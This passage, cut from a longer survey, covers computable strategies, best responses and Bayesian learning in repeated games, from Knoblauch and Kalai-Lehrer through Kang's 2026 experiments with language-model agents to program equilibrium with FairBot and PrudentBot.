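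The matcher therefore wins all but finitely many rounds, knowing only that the evader's policy is a program. But no one could referee this contest, because it would take forever to establish that a program never stops. The matcher could also lose an enormous number of rounds, since there are about 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits. If the evader tossed a coin every round, the matcher would win only half the rounds on average, because no program of this kind generates the tosses.

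Fortnow and Whang had already shown, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, that if the evader's computing time per move grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, the matcher can use a program that always stops. A program can list all such evaders and work through them in the same way.

### Known opponents without a computable best response

In matching pennies, the player needs only to predict the opponent's next move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can also reward or punish the player later for what the player does now. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found two computable opponents that use such rewards and punishments when payoffs are long-run averages. One has no best response, and the other has a best response that no program can follow.

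*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives general versions of both. For example, no best response exists against an opponent that defects until the player first defects, in round *t*, and from then on defects once every *t* + 1 rounds and otherwise cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who keeps defecting from round *t* averages 5 − 4/(*t* + 1), which is 4.6 if the player waits until round 9 and 4.96 if the player waits until round 99. A longer wait always raises the average, but a player who never defects earns 0. This opponent matters little in practice, because a simple program can earn as close to 5 as its designer likes.

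The opponent with an uncomputable best response plays grim trigger, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests, which grim trigger ignores. The player's move in round 2^*t* counts as an answer to the question of what program *t* outputs when given its own number as input. Cooperating is the right answer if the program stops and outputs 0, and defecting is right if it stops and outputs anything else. If the program never stops, either answer is acceptable.

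The opponent runs the programs in the background, a few more steps in each round, so it doesn't need to know the answers in advance. When program *t* stops, the opponent checks what the player did in round 2^*t*, and if the answer was wrong, it defects forever. Each of its moves requires a finite calculation, so its policy is computable. The best response is to give the right answer in every test and cooperate in every other round. Only ten of the first 1,024 rounds are tests, and tests become increasingly rare after that, so this response has a long-run average payoff of 3.

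No program can pass all the tests. Suppose one did. Using its code and the opponent's, we could write another program, with number *k*, that takes any number *n* as input, simulates the game up to round 2^*n*, and outputs 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if the player defects. The player then fails the test in round 2^*k* whichever move it makes, because the right move depends on what program *k* outputs when given its own number. If the player cooperates, the output is 1, so it should have defected. If the player defects, the output is 0, so it should have cooperated.

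Every program therefore fails some test and averages at most 1 in the long run, although there is a policy that averages 3. Tossing a coin to answer each test doesn't help, because infinitely many of the tests have a right answer and at least one of the guesses will almost certainly be wrong.

The player can read all of this opponent's code and predict its next move after any history, but can't compute which of the player's own moves the opponent will later punish. So a complete description of a policy isn't always enough to play optimally against it.

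Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, with long-run average payoffs, opponents that no program can answer optimally exist exactly when the most the player can earn in a round depends on the opponent's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, that maximum is 5 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. In matching pennies, it is 1 whether the opponent plays heads or tails, so a player with the opponent's code can run it each round and match the result.

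An opponent of this kind can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the example, if the player passes every test, both average 3 and neither can do better. But the player's policy in that equilibrium is uncomputable. A designer who expected to meet only other programs would have no reason to add the tests, since the tests would turn lasting cooperation into lasting defection.

Fortnow and Whang construct an opponent whose punishments are temporary but keep recurring. This answers the objection that a program does badly here only because it makes one fatal mistake, after which the optimal play is to always defect, which any program can do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of the usual 5. Play is divided into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase, the opponent checks whether the player's move in a particular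 earlier round was what a particular program would have played. If so, the opponent defects for the whole phase.

Any program that plays this game is itself on the list, so the opponent punishes it infinitely often. By the end of a punishment phase, the program has earned at most 4 per round in half the rounds and at most 1 per round in the other half, so its average is at most 2.5. An uncomputable policy that avoids the forbidden moves averages 4. No program comes within 1.5 of this, even if we ignore its early mistakes. The opponent, however, needs only polynomial time per move.

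Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), extended Knoblauch's result to discounted payoffs. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which rational players earn less than they would if both acted irrationally. The opponents in their result are also part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the punishments these opponents threaten are credible. Nachbar and Zame's conditions were sufficient but not necessary, and *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) gives conditions that are both.

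Discounting makes the problem less serious for a player who will accept a nearly optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.6, the payoffs after round 14 together add less than 0.01 to the player's total. A player with the opponent's code can therefore test all 16,384 sequences of 14 moves, choose the best, and be within 0.01 of the optimum. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the same accuracy requires looking 1,077 rounds ahead, and no computer could test that many sequences one by one.

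### Best responses that cost too much to find

Many economists model players as *finite automata*, which have a fixed number of internal states and switch between them in response to the other player's actions, as tit-for-tat does. A player facing one known automaton has an easy single-agent problem. If payoffs are averaged over the long run, the player looks for the most profitable cycle of states it can reach.

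More opponents make this harder. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a best response can be computed in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is "difficult" otherwise. The player must track every opponent's state at once, and ten automata with ten states each have ten billion combinations of states.

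Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect. In *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Ben-Porath (1990) considered a player who knows only the probabilities with which the opponent uses various automata. We shouldn't then expect a polynomial-time method for finding a best response, or for checking whether a given automaton is one. Ben-Porath found such a method for cases where the number of possible automata is known in advance.

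Nachbar and Zame point out a conceptual problem with using automata as the standard of limited rationality. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find one, but if players can be Turing machines, some of them will play strategies to which there is no computable best response.

Even a single known automaton can be too hard to play against optimally if it switches between states at random, because the player may not know which state it is in. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995) proved that even approximating the best policy against such an automaton is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists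 widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it.

Cryptography provides a simpler example. Suppose an opponent's code contains a very large number, and the opponent defects until the player's moves spell out the number's prime factors in binary. After that, it always cooperates. A player who reads the code knows that it should play the factors, and could in principle find them by trying every possibility. But if the number is hard enough to factor, the player won't find them in any useful time.

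### Simple opponents whose policies are hidden

A player can know an opponent's entire policy and still be unable to compute its moves. For example, "show heads in round *t* if program *t* eventually stops, and tails if it doesn't" describes a policy completely. Yet any program that always gives an answer will mispredict this policy infinitely often, because otherwise we could correct its finitely many mistakes and solve the halting problem. When a policy is hidden, the player has to infer it from the opponent's moves, even if it is so simple that the player could easily respond to it once someone revealed it.

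Fortnow and Whang give an example in which the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has made a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. An automaton with 21 states can implement a lock with a sequence of 20 moves. A player who knows the automaton can open the lock in 20 rounds. Any method used by a player without this knowledge will fail to open some lock of this size in the first million rounds.

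Matching pennies has no such locks, because the player can win any round by predicting the opponent's move. Fortnow and Whang describe a program that learns to beat any finite automaton at this game, using what it learns about the automaton from each loss. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states.

An opponent slightly more complex than a small automaton can be unbeatable in practice, even at matching pennies, if its policy is hidden. Freund and colleagues note that small circuits can compute *pseudo-random functions* of the recent history. Such a function uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient program without the key can distinguish from coin tosses. A player with the key wins every round, while an efficient player without it can expect to win only about half. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Knowing the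 opponent's policy is therefore worth almost half a unit per round, even though the policy is computable and has a short description.

Even if an opponent is simple enough to predict, a player may still need to learn how to influence it. Freund and colleagues show this with a game called *contract*, in which each side chooses 0 or 1 and the player earns 1 only if both choose 1. One of their opponents chooses 1 only if the player made a *sacrifice* at one of certain earlier times, by choosing 0 when the opponent chose 1.

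Suppose the opponent cooperates only if the player sacrificed in at least one of the last two rounds. After one sacrifice, a player who chooses 1 whenever the opponent does earns 1 in each of the next two rounds and nothing after that. A player who alternates between sacrificing and collecting earns 1 every second round indefinitely. Freund and colleagues give an efficient method that earns at least half the best possible payoff against any opponent of this type, without knowing in advance which earlier rounds it checks. The method starts by choosing 0 repeatedly. This fills the history with sacrifices, and the pattern of the opponent's responses shows how often it can be made to cooperate.

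They also give an efficient method for learning to play any game nearly optimally against a finite automaton that may choose its actions at random, if the player can visit all the automaton's states reasonably quickly, which excludes combination locks. Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm for opponents that adapt to the player but have bounded memory. It achieves an ε-best response against these opponents and guarantees a minimum payoff against any others.

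These methods all assume something about which policies the opponent might have. Wyeth and colleagues study players who assume only that the others' policies belong to some countable class and infer the rest from the history of play. Their opponents may make the same kind of inference, so the class should include the policies of players who reason this way.

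## From 1993: Bayesian players who learn one another's policies

A player who doesn't know an opponent's policy can start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each policy the opponent might have, and revise it after every round by Bayes' rule. In matching pennies, suppose a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be tossing a fair coin or always showing heads. After five heads in a row, the probability of "always heads" rises from 1/2 to 32/33. Unlike a no-regret learner, a Bayesian player has a model of the opponent and can use it to predict how the opponent would react to moves that nobody has made yet. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn in this way eventually come close to equilibrium play, provided their priors don't exclude their opponents' actual policies.

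### What Kalai and Lehrer assumed and proved

The players repeat a finite-action game forever and discount later payoffs. They know their own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's, and they see every past action. Each player's policy is a best response, over the whole repeated game, to that player's beliefs about the others. Each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually use. A weaker condition called *absolute continuity* is also sufficient, and requires only that no player gives zero probability to something that could really happen.

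Under these assumptions, for any small ε, with probability 1 the players' future play will, from some round on, stay within ε of play in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Levy (2015) stresses in *Limits to Rational Learning* that the players may rotate among several such equilibria.

The proof relies on a 1962 result by Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which implies that the forecasts of such a player become accurate. It is easiest to see why when the opponent never randomises. Suppose the player's prior gives the opponent's true policy a probability of 1/1000. Given the player's own moves, the probability that the prior assigns to the opponent's first *n* moves is the product of the player's round-by-round forecasts of those moves. This product can't fall below 1/1000, because the true policy alone contributes that much. Each time the player gives the actual move a probability of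 one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most nine times. By the same reasoning, the player gives the actual move less than a 99% chance in at most 687 rounds, however long the game lasts. (If the opponent does randomise, the forecasts approach the opponent's probabilities, not the individual outcomes.)

Each player's policy is a best response to that player's forecasts, so once the forecasts are nearly right, the policy is nearly a best response to what the others will actually do. Errors about the distant future matter little because players discount future payoffs.

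### Grim trigger with an unknown date of first defection

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other follows grim trigger but may start defecting unprovoked from some date onwards. Each assigns positive probability to every possible date and to "never". Whatever the exact probabilities, some policy of this form is a best response, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

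With the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.6, suppose an optimist gives "never" a probability of 0.8, round 1 a probability of 0.1, round 2 a probability of 0.05, and so on, halving each time. Never defecting first then has an expected total of about 6.64, compared with 6.1 for defecting at once. Each further round of cooperation makes the optimist more confident, so the optimist never defects first. A pessimist gives "never" a probability of 0.5, round 1 a probability of 0.25, round 2 a probability of 0.125, and so on. For the pessimist, defecting at once is worth 5.5 and never defecting first is worth about 5.36. Every plan to defect later is worth less than either.

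When two optimists meet, they cooperate forever. After ten rounds, each is about 99.98% sure that the other will never defect first. When an optimist meets a pessimist, the pessimist defects in round 1 and both defect from then on. The optimist has learned the pessimist's date, but the pessimist knows only that the optimist didn't plan to defect in round 1. Both still forecast the rest of the game correctly, and permanent defection is an equilibrium.

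The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach. Two optimists earn a total of 7.5 each, while two pessimists earn 2.5 each. In both pairs, the players learn to predict each other well, but by the time the pessimists have evidence about each other, they have already ruined their chance of cooperating.

### Beliefs that play never tests

The pessimist's ignorance is harmless because it concerns only situations that no longer arise. Players generally learn about the path that play takes. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that a player's forecasts of how an opponent would respond to a deviation can remain badly wrong forever.

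Suppose two players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma each believe that the other follows grim trigger, but both actually cooperate unconditionally. Each player's policy is a best response to their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. But the two policies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could earn 12.5 instead of 7.5 by defecting in every round. Kalai and Lehrer call this a *subjective equilibrium*. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed a closely related idea, *self-confirming equilibrium*, in the same year. In both, players respond optimally to beliefs that are correct about what they observe but may be wrong about everything else.

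Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by changing the policies to match the players' beliefs at histories that play never reaches. In the example, replacing unconditional cooperation with grim trigger gives a Nash equilibrium with the same play. Under their theorem, the players' *behaviour* therefore approaches that of an equilibrium, although their actual policies may not.

This repair can fail when players can't tell who deviated. Suppose Ann can stop or continue, and if she continues, Bob can stop or continue. If both continue, they get 1 each. If either stops, Carl gives 3 to one of them and nothing to the other, without knowing who stopped. Ann continues because she believes Carl would favour Bob, and Bob continues because he believes Carl would favour Ann. Since neither stops, neither sees what Carl would do. But if Carl would favour Ann with probability *p*, Ann could expect 3*p* from stopping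 and Bob 3(1 − *p*). At least one of these is 1.5 or more, which exceeds the 1 they get from continuing, so no policy of Carl's would deter both. Both players continuing is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium outcome, but not a Nash equilibrium outcome. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this problem because they see every action.

### Close to equilibrium but never at one

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach *exact* Nash equilibria. Levy constructed an example in which it doesn't. Six players usually coordinate on one action, but in certain rounds, which become increasingly rare, four of them choose between two actions with roughly equal probability. These four wrongly assign a tiny probability, δ³, to a fifth player doing something unexpected. Levy chose the payoffs so that each of the four is indifferent only if the product of the other three's departures from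 50% equals δ³, so each of them departs by δ. If δ is 0.1, an error of 0.001 in their beliefs moves all four from 50% to 60%.

In Levy's example, δ shrinks from one of these rounds to the next. If δ is proportional to 1/√*n* in the *n*th such round, the errors δ³ have a finite sum, which keeps a grain of truth in the priors. But the squares δ² have an infinite sum, so someone who watched forever could tell the players' behaviour apart from that of any exact equilibrium.

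This limit has little practical importance. Kalai and Lehrer had already shown that, over any fixed number of future rounds, play does approach that of an exact equilibrium. Levy's payoffs are also very finely tuned, and he leaves open whether the same thing can happen with two players.

### Why cautious beliefs conflict with optimal play

A more serious question is why a player's prior should contain a grain of truth. A player can't give positive probability to every policy, because there are uncountably many. No forecasting method succeeds against every opponent, either. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes an opponent with two actions who takes the first whenever the method gives it a probability of one half or less, and otherwise takes the second. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

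The grain of truth is not necessary for good forecasts. Suppose a player believes that the opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. Any exact bias, such as a 0.7 chance of heads, then has a prior probability of zero. But after 70 heads in 100 rounds, the player forecasts heads with probability 71/102, or about 0.696. The player does still need some restricted set of policies to learn about.

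Nachbar wanted a set of policies that doesn't assume the coordination that learning is supposed to explain. He calls a set *neutral* if it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats all players alike and all actions alike, and contains simple variations of its members, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped. It must also include policies that don't randomise. All policies with a memory of at most *k* rounds form a neutral set, as do all policies that a program can carry out.

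He then requires that the players learn to predict each other whichever policies from the set they follow, and that the set contain a best response to each player's prior. Nachbar proves that no priors meet both conditions if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does) and the players are sufficiently impatient. In many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the result holds however patient they are.

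The argument is short for matching pennies. Any policy in the player's set that doesn't randomise loses every round to some opponent policy, and because the set is neutral, the opponent's set contains such a policy. A player who can learn to predict every policy in the opponent's set would learn to predict this one too, and would then want to change policy to stop losing. So the player's original policy can't be a best response. The same is true of policies that randomise, because such a policy is a best response only if the policies it randomises between are also best responses.

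Nachbar gives an example with just three policies: toss a fair coin, always show heads, and always show tails. Suppose both players give all three positive probability but think "always heads" more likely than "always tails". The matcher starts with heads and the evader with tails. Each then responds to what the other did in round 1, so both show tails in round 2. The evader has now seen heads followed by tails, which only the fair coin can produce, and so becomes certain that the matcher is tossing one. Since any choice now seems as good as any other, the evader may keep showing tails and lose every round without changing its belief. The evader never considered the matcher's real policy, which is to copy whatever the opponent showed in round 1.

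Adding more policies doesn't solve the problem. A player who believes that the opponent remembers at most *k* rounds needs to remember more than *k* rounds to respond optimally. If the set contains every policy a program can carry out, and the player can learn to predict all of them, no program can carry out the best response. Kalai and Lehrer's example avoids this problem because defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but its set of policies isn't neutral, since it contains grim trigger but not the version with cooperation and defection swapped. Research on idealised agents since 2015 has found a broad class of policies that does contain a grain of truth.

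Nachbar claims only that caution alone can't guarantee successful learning, which is still possible. Fictitious play, for example, is optimal for an impatient player who believes the opponent is tossing a coin of unknown bias. When both players use it in matching pennies, neither is tossing a coin, but the frequencies of heads and tails still approach one half. *Belief Learning* notes that a 2005 version of Nachbar's theorem also covers players who only approximately optimise, if the approximation is close enough.

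### Matching pennies with private prizes

Nachbar's theorem concerns the set of policies that players consider. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that holds for any priors and any forecasting method, Bayesian or not. In their version of matching pennies, player B buys player A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who shows heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

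Suppose A values the cone at 1.03, the milkshake at 0.98 and losing at 0. If A expects B to show heads with probability *q*, heads is worth 1.03*q* to A and tails is worth 0.98(1 − *q*). The two are equal only if *q* is 0.98/2.01, or about 0.4876. With any other forecast, A strictly prefers one side and shows it for certain. If B forecasts well, B will expect that side and show the other one, which makes A's forecast wrong.

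Both players can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them randomises, and an exact optimiser randomises only when indifferent between actions. A's forecast depends only on A's initial beliefs and the moves so far. There are countably many possible sequences of moves, so A can make only countably many forecasts. If A's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes A exactly indifferent is zero.

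James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. It is harder to apply to patient players, because they might reward and punish each other in predictable ways without randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to gain much from the other. Each must then randomise for many rounds in a row, since a predictable player would let the other gain. But players randomise only when they are indifferent between their actions, and the tastes that would keep both indifferent for that long have probability zero.

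Their theorem covers any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Before play starts, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, and each player sees only their own. The players know the distribution of these amounts, optimise exactly, and base their forecasts only on observed actions. With probability 1, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. (Occasional bad forecasts are allowed, as long as the average squared error falls to zero.)

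An outside observer might not notice any failure, because total heads and tails may still approach equilibrium frequencies and, as in Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, a player whose choices depend on private tastes can look random to everyone else. *Belief Learning* adds, however, that if the payoffs have a positive probability of being exactly those of ordinary matching pennies, players who respond optimally and learn to predict play would end up mixing evenly whenever those were the true payoffs.

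### Players who settle for nearly optimal play

The impossibility in Foster and Young's theorem depends on exact optimisation. If B mixes evenly, A earns 0.515 on average by showing heads, which is its best response, and 0.5025 by mixing evenly too. A player who doesn't mind earning 0.0125 less per round can therefore randomise, and the other player can learn to predict this.

*Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality* (Noguchi, 2006) builds on this idea with players who choose nearly optimal actions but always leave some probability on every other action, with the probabilities varying smoothly as their beliefs change. Noguchi constructs priors with which such players almost surely reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in any finite game, without knowing one another's payoffs. For any given prior, he can construct such a prior with which players also approximately learn to predict every policy they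 could learn to predict with the given one, so they don't have to become worse at forecasting other opponents to reach equilibrium with each other.

However, Noguchi's priors are carefully designed. They build on a method in which players test a hypothesis about the opponent and search at random for a new one when it fails. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that such a procedure becomes rational because the players anticipate its consequences in their priors. Noguchi has shown that suitable priors exist, but someone designing an agent to play an unfamiliar opponent would still need a reason to expect the opponent's prior to be suitable too.

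Noguchi accepts that Nachbar's conflict remains even when players only approximately optimise. But he points out that Nachbar requires a player to be able to predict the opponent under each of many policies the player might follow. For play to converge, the player only has to predict the opponent while following the policy the player actually chooses.

### Learning only what an optimising opponent would do

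Norman also thinks Nachbar asks for too much. His example is a game in which two players earn something only when their choices differ.

| | Second player: H | Second player: T |
|---|---|---|
| First player: H | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| First player: T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the first player always chooses H, Nachbar's argument uses an "evil twin", an opponent who also always chooses H and so holds the first player to 0. The twin gets 0 too, but would get 2 by switching to T. Norman argues that rational players don't need to be able to learn such behaviour, because no optimising opponent would keep behaving that way. They only need to learn the play that results when both of them optimise. He proves that if the players' policies remain nearly optimal given their beliefs, and the players learn to predict the path those policies produce, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

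A neutral set of policies can meet this weaker requirement in coordination games. Suppose both players know that neither remembers more than a fixed number of rounds, and each starts with a uniform prior over all policies within that limit. Norman shows that if the limit is high enough, some nearly optimal policies in the set lead the players to coordinate permanently. The players must know a limit on each other's memory because, without one, two policies that have looked alike so far could differ by any amount later.

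Norman showed that learning *can* succeed in these games, but not that it always will. Nachbar's three-policy example also applies when both players want their coins to match. If one starts with heads and the other with tails, each may switch to the other's first choice and then stay there, so their coins never match.

Norman's positive result doesn't extend to every game. To see where it stops, we can compare two payoffs for each player. The *minmax* payoff is the least to which an opponent can hold the player if the player knows the opponent's mix and responds optimally:

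φ₁ = min_y max_x *u*₁(*x*, *y*).

The other is what the player could get by announcing a pure action and letting the opponent respond optimally, with any ties going against the player:

Φ*₁ = max_a min_(b ∈ BR₂(a)) *u*₁(*a*, *b*),

where BR₂(*a*) is the set of the second player's best responses to *a*. A game is *MM\** if Φ* is less than φ for every player.

| Game | Minmax payoff φ | Announced-action payoff Φ* | MM*? |
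|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | No |

In an MM* game, an optimising opponent who could predict a player's actions would hold the player to Φ* on average. The player would learn to expect this, but a player who responds optimally must expect at least φ, which is higher. Nachbar's conflict therefore returns even under Norman's weaker requirement. Norman proves this for players who aren't too patient.

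Norman's positive result therefore doesn't cover matching pennies. Every two-player zero-sum game in which both players have to randomise to secure the value is MM*, because the opponent's best response to an announced action is also the most harmful one. In these games, von Neumann's theorem gives each player a mixed strategy that secures the value without any forecast of the opponent's play.

### Language models that sample a hypothesis

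Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this theory to language models with no extra training for the games ("zero-shot"). Kang argues that such models don't reliably maximise expected payoff, and that it is more realistic to treat them as sampling a guess and acting on it. In Kang's model, an agent keeps a probability for each policy on a finite menu, draws one according to these probabilities, and plays a best response to it.

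Acting on a single guess costs something while the agent is unsure. If *p*_k is the probability of the *k*th policy on the menu and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with a best response to the agent's full beliefs is at most

1 − Σ_k *p*_k²,

which is the probability that two independent draws would give different policies. With two candidates at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02. So if the agent becomes nearly certain of the right policy, sampling becomes nearly as good as optimising. It doesn't need to separate policies that would give it the same payoffs from then on.

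Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof follows Norman's and excludes MM* games, so it doesn't cover matching pennies. It also assumes that each agent's menu contains the opponent's true policy and that the evidence eventually singles out that policy, or others equivalent to it.

The menu assumption is demanding when the opponent is also an agent of this kind. The opponent's true policy is then the whole procedure of updating, sampling and responding, and the menu has to contain a policy that behaves in the same way. This is the grain of truth again, which the proof assumes without explaining where it comes from. Kang calls it a modelling requirement, which in practice means that the agent's beliefs must be expressive enough not to rule out what the opponent does. That may be hard to ensure with a short menu.

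Kang also tested the model Qwen 3.5-27B with three decision rules. Under the *direct* rule, the model chose an action with its usual reasoning switched off. Under *predict-then-act*, it forecast the opponent's next action and then responded to it. Under the *sampling* rule, it named a policy the opponent might be following, and a program simulated several replies and picked the best. Two copies of the model using the same rule played each other in 20 runs per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

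The five games were battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes; the prisoner's dilemma; a game between two firms that run promotions; a game in which a helper wants a recipient to work; and a game in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. In the first experiment, any action pair from a one-shot equilibrium or from a chosen cooperative equilibrium counted as a success. This standard is easy to meet, since permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets it. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that the direct rule scored 0% in the seller's game.

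The second experiment counted only the cooperative path. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players cooperate, and a player who cooperates while the other defects then defects for three rounds before cooperating again. The third experiment used the same standard but hid the payoff table, so each agent saw only its own payoff after each round, with random noise added. The results table gives the percentage of rounds in which both players followed the cooperative path.

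| Game | Known payoffs: direct | Known payoffs: predict-then-act | Known payoffs: sampling | Hidden payoffs: direct | Hidden payoffs: predict-then-act | Hidden payoffs: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotions | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
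| Seller and buyer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

The large gap between the rules fits the theory. A player who looks only one round ahead has no reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, however well they predict the opponent. To see the value of cooperating, the player must predict how the opponent will respond in later rounds, which requires a hypothesis about the opponent's whole policy.

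But the prompts gave the agents a lot of help in finding the right hypothesis, by describing the cooperative policies and telling each agent to expect its opponent to follow them. Kang therefore treats success as evidence that the model can carry out such a policy once it has favourable beliefs, not that it can discover the policy unaided. The sampling rule also relied on a program to compare long-term plans. Kang's motivating question is about independently developed agents, but every opponent in these experiments was a copy of the same model, using the same rule and list of policies.

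When payoffs were hidden, the sampling agents also had to learn their own payoffs. Each drew a payoff table at random from a finite set that included the true one, along with a guess about the opponent. They still did far better than the other agents, but they left the cooperative path in between a fifth and just over a quarter of the scored rounds.

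## From 2004: games in which players can read one another's policies

Kang's agents had to infer each other's policies from play. In a *program game*, each player instead submits a program to play some ordinary game, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the usual payoffs for those actions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player could earn more by changing only their own program.

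Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops so that every program reaches a decision. Rubinstein's version and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) instead assign a default action to any program that never stops.

In this game, the programs can read each other's policies. But the people who submit them choose at the same time, so each person still has to guess what kind of program the other will send.

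### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its own text with the opponent's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects. The player who switched then earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so neither player has a reason to switch.

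Defection still earns more than cooperation against any fixed *action*. But here the opponent's action depends on which program the player submits, so a player can't switch to defection and leave the opponent cooperating. People make similar conditional commitments without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of sellers who promise to match competitors' prices and of contracts that each party honours only if the other does.

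The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also finds it in work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard explained how a program can recognise its own text without containing an endless series of copies of itself. Howard's program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. These instructions check that the other program also has this form and matches the quoted text.

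Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Each self-recognising program earns 13 points, 8 from its four copies and 5 from the defectors, while each defector earns 9.

This design is weak because it recognises only exact copies. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to the program produces a new type that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know them in advance. Comparing texts therefore works only if the players have already settled on the same text, and arranging that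 is much of the problem.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that bases its choice on what other programs do, regardless of how they are written. Their *FairBot* looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

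Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does.

1. By design, if *A* is provable then *B* is true, and if *B* is provable then *A* is true.
2. Suppose "*A* and *B*" were provable. Then *A* and *B* would each be provable, so both would be true.
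3. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore proves that *if* "*A* and *B*" is provable, then it is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever arithmetic proves something of this form about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So "*A* and *B*" is provable, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots can have different authors, be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this proof it adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that an opponent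 like FairBot would fail to find a proof that the defecting program cooperates.

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
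| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

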